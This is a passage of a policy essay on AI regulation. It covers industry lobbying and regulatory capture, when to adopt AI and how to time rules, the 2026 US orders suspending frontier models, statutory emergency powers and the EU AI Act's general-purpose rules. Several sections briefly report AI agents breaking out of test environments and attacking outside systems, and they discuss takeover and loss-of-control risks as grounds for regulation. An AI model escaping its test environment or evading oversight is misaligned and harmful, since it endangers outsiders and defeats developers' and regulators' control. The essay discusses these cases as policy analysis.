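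Much more money has gone into elections. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that opposes state AI laws, raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers were the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It announced that it would oppose the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the state assembly. Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

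Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic's donation shows this is an exaggeration, although its opponents had far more to spend. Total spending doesn't measure how much influence either side bought, because donors also give to candidates who already agree with them, and a threat to spend may change a legislator's vote without any money being spent.

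The midterm elections of November 2026 showed that voters can have more influence than this money, at least over how much attention AI gets. Stigler's theory depends on the public hardly noticing what a policy costs it. In an exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice of candidate. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and many promised to investigate AI companies and Nvidia.

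The result is an ambiguous defeat for the industry's spending. Leading the Future supported candidates from both parties, and a president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections. The poll also combined AI with data centres, which voters may dislike because of the effect on their electricity bills. Companies can also still negotiate a rule's definitions and exemptions after an election has decided who writes it.

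### The charge that companies weaken rules

California's SB 1047 is the most often cited example. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, hire outside auditors, and keep the ability to shut the models down. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Partly in response to Anthropic, Wiener dropped a proposed state agency and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

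Newsom objected that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous. But a year later he signed SB 53, which also selects developers by size, so that objection can't fully explain his veto. SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure and requires no audits, and Anthropic endorsed it before it passed.

The industry plainly acted, and the final law asked less of developers. The case for capture is weaker on the other conditions. Nancy Pelosi, several other Democratic members of Congress and some prominent AI researchers also opposed SB 1047. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their report recommended much of what SB 53 contains. One of the group's leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047 and had founded a company with money from Andreessen Horowitz. Another, Mariano-Florentino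 Cuéllar, had written a chapter on how agencies resist capture for Carpenter and Moss's book. Even if companies caused the whole change, Carpenter and Moss would call it weak capture as long as SB 53 left the public better off than no law.

Colorado retreated further. Its 2024 AI Act required companies to take reasonable care that AI systems did not discriminate in decisions such as hiring and lending. Governor Jared Polis signed it but asked legislators to revise it before it took effect. In 2025, after technology companies had lobbied against it, legislators postponed it by five months, and in 2026 they replaced it. But the law would have applied to ordinary employers and lenders as well as AI developers. Polis also worried about its cost to state and local government, and the Justice Department was suing by the time legislators replaced it. With so many opponents, nobody can say how much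 of the law would have survived if AI companies had not opposed it.

The evidence on Nvidia is more direct, because one company wanted a particular change and got it. According to Lau and colleagues, the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. It is less clear whether the change harmed the public. Huang argues that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, while members of both parties in Congress think they endanger national security.

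The companies' best defence is that they know things legislators don't and can improve a bad rule by explaining what is wrong with it. A drafter can test a company's objection by asking for a substitute that would prevent the same harm. A company that objects that an audit is unworkable should be able to describe a workable one. If it offers only a voluntary programme, as the oil industry did in 1991, it probably wants to avoid the duty altogether.

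### The charge that leading companies want to exclude rivals

In May 2023 Sam Altman suggested to a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. Critics suspected that he wanted to hinder competitors. In 2025 David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by stirring up fear. Dickinson (2026) argues more broadly in *Law Proofing the Future* that laws written for a particular technology suit its largest companies because those companies help to write them. He would rely mostly on courts and general law instead.

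Philip Morris's example and Macedoni and Weinberger's data make the suspicion reasonable, but the AI laws passed so far don't fit it well. Cigarette rules applied to small makers as well as large ones, whereas SB 53 and Illinois's audit law burden the leaders and leave most small rivals alone. Altman told the senators not to hold back smaller companies and open-source developers. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous, which would be an odd position if he wanted a licence to protect him.

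A company may also want its rivals regulated for a less sinister reason. In the two-developer example, each developer gains 10 from a rule that makes both careful, even though it drives neither out of the market. So we can't tell from a company's support for a rule whether it wants to end a race or win it.

The charge is more plausible for some designs than for others. A licensing system with slow approvals would favour companies that already had licences, much as the airline board favoured existing airlines. A rule requiring developers to control their models after release would be easy to follow for companies that run their own models, but almost impossible for those that let anyone download them. It may be a good safety rule, but drafters should consider which companies are asking for it.

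One way to test a company's motives is to offer it a version of the rule that is just as safe but cheaper for small rivals, for example by having the government test their models for free. A company that cares about safety has no reason to object, so one that loses interest probably supported the original rule more for the costs it imposed on rivals than for the testing.

Legislators can also remove a competitive advantage from a bill. An early version of California's SB 813 offered legal protection to certified developers, and legislators removed most of it.

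### Who supplies the evidence

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how companies influence it. Fifteen mentioned setting the agenda, or deciding which problems officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten influence over academic research, and nine control of information. Seven thought that officials defer to companies because of the companies' status. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to weak rules, no rules or too much emphasis on some goals over others. The interviews are useful for finding out where to look for company influence, but opinions can't show that a company changed any particular policy.

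*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested one of these channels. When a federal agency proposes a rule or asks for information, anyone can send it written comments. If companies were overwhelming officials with technical material, their comments should contain a lot of it. Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI proposals and requests, and counted the sources each comment cited.

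| Who commented | Sources cited, compared with a company's comment of the same length |
|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.6 times as many |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 times |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 times |
| Universities | 2.4 times |

Companies cited websites far more often than research. Trade associations, which often speak for companies, cited more than three times as many legal sources as the companies did. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture officials through information.

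This is good evidence against one specific theory, but not against the others. A company's claim about its own unreleased model needs no citation, and it may influence an official more than ten academic papers. Tran and colleagues also left out reports that commenters attached to their submissions, and they measured what people sent to agencies, not what agencies did with it. They mention earlier research that found businesses had more influence than others on final rules. Companies can also talk to officials in private, where nobody can count their sources.

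### Protecting the regulator

**Separating safety from promotion.** After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the Interior Department divided the Minerals Management Service so that different offices collected the money, leased the seabed and enforced safety. Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 for a similar reason, because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill would both give the Commerce Department a role in suspending dangerous AI models. That department's main job is to help American business, and it approved the chip sales to China. A separate safety agency would have a clearer purpose, but it would still answer to politicians, who may want AI investment as much as earlier politicians wanted oil.

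**A paid advocate can represent the public.** Many American states fund an office that represents customers when an electricity company asks to raise its prices. This addresses Stigler's problem, because nobody has to give up time or money to oppose a cost of $25. Moss and Carpenter report that the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz found such programmes work best when the advocates have expertise, legitimacy and a common purpose. An advocate on AI regulation would have to represent people who may never use the technology but could be harmed by an accident, and who may disagree about how much risk to accept. A levy on large developers could pay for the office, as long as the developers had no say over its budget or staff.

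**Limits on job moves need care.** An official who hopes to work for a company may treat it gently. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues, in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), studied 336 lawyers at the American securities regulator, and their results mostly suggest that the prospect of a private job made the lawyers more aggressive, because they wanted to show their skill. Some in Washington, though, may have gone easier on companies.

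A long ban on working for AI companies would also discourage the experts a regulator most needs from joining. A narrower rule would stop officials from handling any matter involving a company once they have started talking to it about a job, and from lobbying their old colleagues for a year or two after they leave. The inspector in Louisiana would have broken the first part of that rule.

**One safeguard is expertise inside government.** Cuéllar compared American health agencies with the bureau that regulates gun dealers and found that the health agencies were more independent of the industries they regulated, partly because they had their own scientists. The Boeing case shows the risk of leaving most of the knowledge with the company. McCarty suggests giving specialists careers that do not depend on the industry. For AI, that would mean much higher salaries and enough computing power to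 run their own tests. Several agencies would be harder for a company to capture than one, but splitting a small group of experts among them could make each agency more dependent on developers.

**Open records.** A law could require each company to state in its lobbying reports whether it supports or opposes a rule, publish any wording it proposes and list its meetings with the officials writing the rule. The agency could explain which suggestions it accepted and why. Journalists and researchers could then compare a company's wording with the final text, the kind of evidence that Carpenter and Moss found missing for the airlines. Some discussions about security would have to stay secret, and companies might move others to private dinners. But a company that asks for a weaker rule in public has to give a reason, and its opponents can respond to that reason before the rule is final.

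## Timing the rule and planning its revision

Legislators who keep the industry from writing a rule still have to decide when to pass it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this difficulty, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

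People can quickly come to depend on an AI model. When the US government acted against a newly released Anthropic model in June 2026, the company objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had already deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people.

Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct if they prove wrong, since he did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock similarly argue that anyone who thinks AI could transform society has an overwhelmingly strong reason to keep the government's options open. They assume that AI could transform society and do not defend the claim. A government that wants to keep its options open must still decide how fast people should adopt AI while it learns about the harms.

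### Learning with time or learning from use

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model a technology that makes many sectors of the economy more productive but may turn out to be dangerous. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it may be unable to stop using it. Each year without a disaster makes the technology look safer, so the best policy is to adopt it slowly at first and faster later. In their model, faster progress can justify slower adoption when the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, because using a more productive technology then risks more damage. They also find that applying one policy to every sector helps but is generally not enough.

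The economist Joshua Gans reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025). He assumes that regulators learn about harms by watching people use AI. Delaying adoption then postpones both the harms and their discovery, and faster adoption can reveal problems sooner. His case is stronger if people can stop using the technology once they discover a problem. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, by contrast, society learns about harms over time regardless of how much it uses the technology.

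Suppose a new AI tool would be worth 10 a month to the public, but has a one-in-five chance of containing a hidden fault. Within six months, the fault would cause 1,000 in harm if everyone used the tool, or 100 if a tenth of people did. Once anyone finds the fault, the developer can fix it for free.

| Policy | Expected loss if six months of tests would reveal the fault | Expected loss if only use would reveal it |
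|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone now | 200 | 200 |
| Wait six months, then release to everyone | 60 | 260 |
| Release to a tenth of people for six months, then to everyone | 74 | 74 |

Waiting is the best option if tests work and the worst if they don't. The limited release does fairly well either way, but only because it also limits the harm. If a single user could cause the full harm of 1,000, as with a model that escapes its developer's control, the loss from the limited release would be 254. A drafter therefore has to ask how officials would learn of each danger and how much damage the first incident would do.

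Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, also favour trials. They recommend that the regulator first choose between immediate release and a controlled trial, then use what it learns to decide whether to release the system or withdraw it. They find that charging developers for expected harm does not produce the best result, because people disagree about the risks and a regulator can't see what developers expect. The break-ins of 2026 show that a developer can learn about serious dangers before release, but also that its tests can harm outsiders.

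### How two disasters changed American drug law

In 1937 a company in Tennessee sold a liquid form of an antibacterial drug without testing whether the solvent was poisonous. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. No law required a safety test. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because its label called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

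Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The company could start selling after 60 days unless the FDA objected or extended the review. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly found the application incomplete, and each new submission restarted the 60-day period. She had still not approved the drug in late 1961, when doctors in Europe and Australia linked it to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, but relatively few in the United States, where companies had distributed it only for trials.

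Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, but his bill was stalled until the thalidomide disaster gave it the support it needed. The resulting 1962 law made companies prove that a drug worked, as well as that it was safe, and barred them from selling it until the FDA approved it. The disaster affected the law's timing more than its contents, since the bill already existed and thalidomide's danger had nothing to do with whether it worked. Drafters therefore have good reason to prepare a careful bill before an accident creates demand for one.

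The economist Sam Peltzman found in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year to about 16 after the 1962 law, and concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. But the number had begun to fall before 1962, and it also fell in countries without such a law, so the law probably caused only part of the decline. The law also had benefits. When the FDA reviewed more than 3,000 products that had gone on sale under the old law, it found that about three in ten didn't work as claimed.

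Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the agency has worked to target dates. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimates that faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs approved in that period led to the loss of at most 56,000. Faster approval was therefore worthwhile, but the deadlines carried their own risk. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons, though FDA officials disputed the data.

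Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, called in 2026 for an "FDA for AI" that would license frontier models, and the administration then backed away from the idea, according to Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*. The comparison with drugs is weaker than it looks because a trial of an AI model can injure people who have never heard of it, whereas drug trials enrol people who have agreed to take part, and most of the harm from a bad drug falls on those who take it.

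### How quickly AI and the law move

Congress passed the 1938 drug law five years after the first bill appeared. State legislatures have moved faster on AI, but their laws take time to have any effect. Illinois enacted its audit law in July 2026, and the first audits will begin in 2028. OpenAI planned the public launch of GPT-5.6 for 9 July 2026, and by 19 November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra.

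Some developers expect dangerous abilities to arrive as quickly as new model versions, though version numbers are a poor measure of danger. In September, Amodei warned that within a year, and perhaps within six months, an AI system might be able to direct enough agents to seize control of the whole internet, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. He was arguing for an industry-wide slowdown when he said this, and he may be wrong. But if he is right, a system could have this ability before Illinois has received a single audit report, and a law that takes two years to start working could come too late.

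### When the executive acts alone

A president can act much faster than a legislature. President Trump planned to sign a broad executive order on AI on 21 May 2026 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The narrower order he signed on 2 June gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary system in which developers could let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the text of that order, says that nothing in the section on this system authorises compulsory licensing.

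Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. To be sure of complying, Anthropic abruptly disabled both models for everyone. It said the department's letter gave no details of the danger, but officials seemed worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said the technique had exposed only minor software flaws that other companies' models could also find.

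This was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The department lifted the order on 30 June, less than three weeks after issuing it (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026).

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI said customers would need government clearance to use the model. The limit ended in early July, after the Commerce Department's testers examined the model. A White House official then denied that the government had approved anything, saying no permission was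 "required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Anthropic received its letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and shut down two models in response. No court or legislature could have acted so quickly. The speed would have been valuable if either model had been as dangerous as officials feared, and a government that learns of an imminent attack needs some way to act that fast.

But nobody outside the government can tell whether the orders prevented any harm. Meyer and Sitaraman (2025) explain in *Presidential Regulation* that presidents increasingly regulate companies this way because Congress is deadlocked, courts review ordinary agency rules more strictly than they used to, and judges defer to presidents on national security. They argue that this kind of regulation is less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute or an ordinary agency rule. Presidents can also undo each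 other's orders. President Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results with the government, but Trump scrapped that requirement, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). Officials then had to improvise when a similar problem came up.

Unpredictable orders also do little to make safety profitable, because developers can't avoid them by being careful. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) points out that Anthropic had shown the government its model before release and worked with officials to reduce the risks. Anthropic still lost the model for 18 days. In the two-developer example, suppose officials block three models in ten, regardless of how carefully developers built them. Against a careful rival, a developer then earns 35 on average by being careful and 49 by rushing. If officials block the same number of models but only rushed ones, being careful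 earns 50 and becomes the better choice.

Some of the order's critics still want the government to have such a power. Anthropic supports one under a clear and fair statutory process. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group ARI, says the government must be able to block a model in extraordinary situations, but that the decision needs protection from "impulse and political favoritism". The Cato Institute (2026) objects that the secrecy conflicts with the rule of law and that developers had no warning the government would use export controls this way.

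### Putting an emergency power in a statute

Several bills would give officials a power of this kind. A Senate draft from September 2026 would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when AI systems cause certain catastrophic incidents, according to Crowell & Moring. A shutdown at that point would help contain a disaster, but it would come too late for some dangers.

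A drafter can keep the speed of June's orders and remove some of their faults by adapting a court procedure. An American federal judge can issue a temporary order without first hearing the other side, but it normally lasts no more than 14 days and can be extended once for the same length. An AI statute could let an official suspend a model at once, require written reasons the same day, and end the suspension after two weeks unless a judge extended it. The government would later have to publish its reasons, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Under these rules, Anthropic could have learned what to fix and other developers could have learned what to avoid.

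### Expiry dates, reviews and technical standards

An expiry date forces legislators to look at a law again, but it also gives anyone who benefits from the law's end a reason to stall. The American ban on certain semi-automatic weapons lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it, so opponents didn't have to win a vote to repeal it. An expiry date works better when both sides would lose something if the law lapsed. The drug-fee law expires every five years, and Congress has always renewed it because otherwise companies would face slower reviews and the FDA would lose staff. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* describes a June 2026 draft in which the limit on state laws would have ended after three years, so developers would have had to return to Congress to keep it.

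Scheduled reviews keep a rule in force while officials reconsider it. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air-quality standards every five years. The agency has often been late, but citizens can sue to make it act. Five years would be too long for a rule on testing frontier models. A drafter could require a review every year and after any serious incident, and let outsiders sue if the regulator skips one.

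For details that change faster still, a legislature can set the goal and leave the technical standards to an agency. A statute might require developers to keep test agents isolated, and the agency could update the list of required measures. American courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws in 2024, so Congress has to state clearly what the agency may change. It should let the agency lower computing thresholds as well as raise them. But an agency with few experts may adopt whatever standard the industry suggests.

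Ramzanali and Lenhart compare the result of governments neglecting this work to the debt that programmers build up when they patch old code instead of rewriting it. Export controls on a model used inside the United States are such a patch, because officials relied on a law written mainly to control what leaves the country.

### When the regulator misses its deadline

Any system of review before release needs a rule for what happens if the reviewers run out of time. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. It would require developers of covered models to give the National Security Agency access before release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by 30 more, to judge whether the model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack or build a chemical, biological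 or radiological weapon. A developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before deployment. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model anyway, according to MeriTalk.

Treating the agency's silence as permission, much as the 1938 drug law did, protects developers from officials who are slow or who use delay to punish a company they dislike. But it also lets opponents of the reviews easily weaken them by keeping the agency short of staff. Developers could even submit several models at once and expect some to go unreviewed.

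In the two-developer example, blocking 30 per cent of rushed models was just enough to make a developer careful when its rival was careful too. If the agency missed half its deadlines and those models went out unreviewed, it would block only 15 per cent. Rushing would then earn 59.5 on average, compared with 50 for being careful.

Since 1962, drugs have had to stay off the market until the FDA approves them. The same default for AI models would protect better against a catastrophe, but a shortage of reviewers would also delay harmless models and hurt their customers. The rule could set different defaults for different models. If the agency missed its deadline, a model that did poorly in its developer's own weapons tests could stay blocked until the review was finished, while others could be released to a limited group of customers. Fees from developers could pay for enough reviewers, as they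 do for drugs. The clock should start only when the developer has submitted everything the law requires, because the power to send back an incomplete application let the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey keep thalidomide off the market.

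## A full assessment of one regime: the EU's rules for general-purpose AI

We can work through all these decisions using the European Union's AI Act, because it already binds frontier developers from several countries and officials have begun to enforce it. Most of the Act, adopted in 2024, governs finished products. It bans some, such as systems that manipulate people in harmful ways, and sets conditions for others that it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models and applies to any company that puts one on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

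### The duties and the Code of Practice

The Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to document the model for the authorities and for businesses that build on it. Providers must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

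Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers must test the model, partly by attacking it, and must assess and reduce the dangers it poses. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model from hackers. According to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026), Commission guidance names four dangers: biological attacks, loss of control over a model, hacking and large-scale manipulation.

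The Act leaves most of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice. Independent experts wrote the Code, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports. The experts went through three drafts, took comments from nearly 1,000 companies, researchers and campaign groups, and finished more than two months late.

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs it writes a safety framework, sets its own limits for acceptable risk, and promises to go ahead with a model only if the risks stay within those limits. Before release, the company sends a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. The company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical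 infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, and ten for a death.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Refusing to sign the Code did not free Meta from the Act's duties. Signing mostly saves a company some argument with the regulator, because it can point to the Code as evidence that it complies, while a company that hasn't signed must show that its own methods are adequate. The Commission can also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Mätzler, a lawyer for providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects providers to sign the Code or comply with its three chapters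 in another way.

### Harms and instruments

The four dangers mostly threaten outsiders, so the Act targets harms that profit incentives are least likely to prevent. The copyright duties also protect outsiders. The duty to inform businesses that build on a model probably adds less, because corporate buyers can ask for the information themselves.

The Act relies mainly on a management standard, like the American rules for meat plants. It also requires some disclosure, more to officials than to the public. Companies do not need a licence. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the threshold, and can then sell the model without waiting for an answer. The Act does not put a price on risk or require insurance.

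Liability comes from other laws. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposal that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI. A revised product liability directive, which EU countries must apply from 9 December 2026, makes producers liable for defective software without proof of negligence. Only individuals can claim under it, so neither Hugging Face after the July break-in nor the organisations that Anthropic's models attacked could have used it.

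### Whom the rules bind

DeepSeek-V3 would fall below even the EU's computing threshold, which is lower than the American one. The Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold after considering its abilities and number of users. The Act also has no revenue test, so a rich start-up without sales gets no exemption for being small. Such a start-up would escape most of the duties only while it kept its model off the European market.

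Companies that modify someone else's model are harder to classify. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company becomes a provider if its modification takes more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the company could use up to 10²⁵ on changes without becoming a provider. This spares thousands of businesses that adapt models for their own work from a provider's obligations. But someone can strip the safeguards from a downloadable model with less than a thousandth of the original computing, so the test doesn't catch the modification that matters most for safety.

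The EU has postponed its high-risk rules, which were meant to apply to many of the businesses that build on these models. For now, it therefore regulates the models' developers more tightly than those businesses. This is less worrying than the reverse, because in Laufer and colleagues' model, a minimum safety standard for the downstream business alone can make products less safe.

The rules also cover Chinese developers. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that the Commission has sent questions to some of them. A developer that releases its model under an open licence is exempt from some documentation requirements, unless the model has systemic risk. The rules are harder to enforce once people have downloaded the weights.

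### What officials can measure, and who checks

The AI Office relies mainly on what companies tell it about themselves. In November 2026 three campaign groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, complained that the most demanding duties depend on providers' self-declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

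Outside testing might fill the gap. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to use external experts. The Act's text is less clear. It requires companies to evaluate their models, but its preamble allows for internal or independent external testing. The Code does call for independent evaluators, but it makes exceptions, for instance when a company has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. A company that refused to sign the Code could therefore dispute that it has to use them.

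The AI Office's power to test models itself is, on paper, the strongest part of the regime. Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), officials can demand a model's weights, its source code and access to the machines it runs on. They can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers do, which makes it harder to train the next model to pass the test. The Commission chooses any outside experts and considers whether they have had a contract with a developer in the past twelve months. The developer can object to an expert but cannot choose the replacement. This way of choosing testers is much closer to the Gujarat experiment than to the audits in Illinois.

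Sixty independent scientists advise the office and can, by majority vote, warn it of a systemic risk. A third of them can ask the office to request information from a developer, but the office may refuse, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

None of this has yet produced a public test result. The Next Web reported that in the months before August 2026, the office and its evaluators struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Virkkunen told the Parliament that access would become mandatory where necessary once the new powers took effect (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). By early December, the Commission had not announced any evaluation under those powers.

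### Enforcement from August to December 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Tech Policy Press, *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*). Models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring models after release. The other went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training material nor joined informal talks with the office. Virkkunen put the first group at about ten companies and the second at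 about twenty, while Mondaq counts more than thirty in the second. Some developers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the Commission documents about their break-ins. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On 6 November it sent them more questions. Virkkunen explained that the companies had been reporting incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

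According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the office asked about every case in which a model had broken out of its test environment, including whether it affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. By early December the Commission had announced no formal proceedings, breach findings or fines under the general-purpose rules.

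Officials and legislators also disagree about how well the reporting duty worked. Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had told them of the incidents before making them public, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Financial Express. Brando Benifei, the Parliament's lead member on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog." Both accounts may be true, since the Commission may not have passed on what it knew.

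### The dispute over testing

The break-ins happened during tests, and the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so several lawyers think it doesn't apply. A Commission official conceded that the rules don't cover the testing phase, but argued that they apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as it did at Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*).

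The official's reading is hard to support if the model was still unreleased, because a model that escapes from a test has not obviously been placed on the market. But one of the two OpenAI models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had planned to launch publicly on 9 July. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* gives the same date for the start of the test that led to the attack. If Sol was on sale in Europe by then, OpenAI already had duties under the Act for it, and the exemption is a weaker defence.

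The dispute exposes a fault in the drafting, whoever wins. Legislators wrote the exemption to protect research, at a time when a model in a laboratory could do little harm to anyone outside it. California's SB 53, by contrast, also covers models that large developers use only internally. The EU could keep its exemption for small experiments and end it for models above the computing threshold.

### Whether the penalty is credible

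The maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover may be smaller than the gain from a rushed launch. The Commission's power to keep a model off the market is a greater threat to companies. It can order a company to withdraw a model, and in an urgent case it can block sales on a provisional finding of a breach, before it opens proceedings. A company facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, and the Commission can impose the fine up to five years after the breach.

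Developers may doubt that it will come to this. The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people in July, according to The Next Web. Virkkunen put it at over 40, out of more than 140 in the whole AI Office. If the unit concentrated on the ten or so companies that received the safety questions, it would have about four people for each. Five members of the Parliament from different political groups had warned in May that the office's resources did not match its tasks.

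The Commission's record under a similar law suggests that fines will take time. In December 2025, two years after opening the case, it fined the social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. Within weeks the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed that law, from entering the country. Most frontier developers are American, so a large fine under the AI Act could also provoke a political response from the US government.

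### What companies changed

The best test of the regime is what companies did differently because of it, and here the evidence is thin.

| Conduct | When it began | Did the EU's rules cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish safety frameworks | 2023 and 2024 | No, since the frameworks came before the duties |
| OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training and tests | August 2026 | Probably not |
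| Both companies report incidents to the Commission | By July 2026 | Probably |
| Companies answer the AI Office's questions | Autumn 2026 | Very probably |

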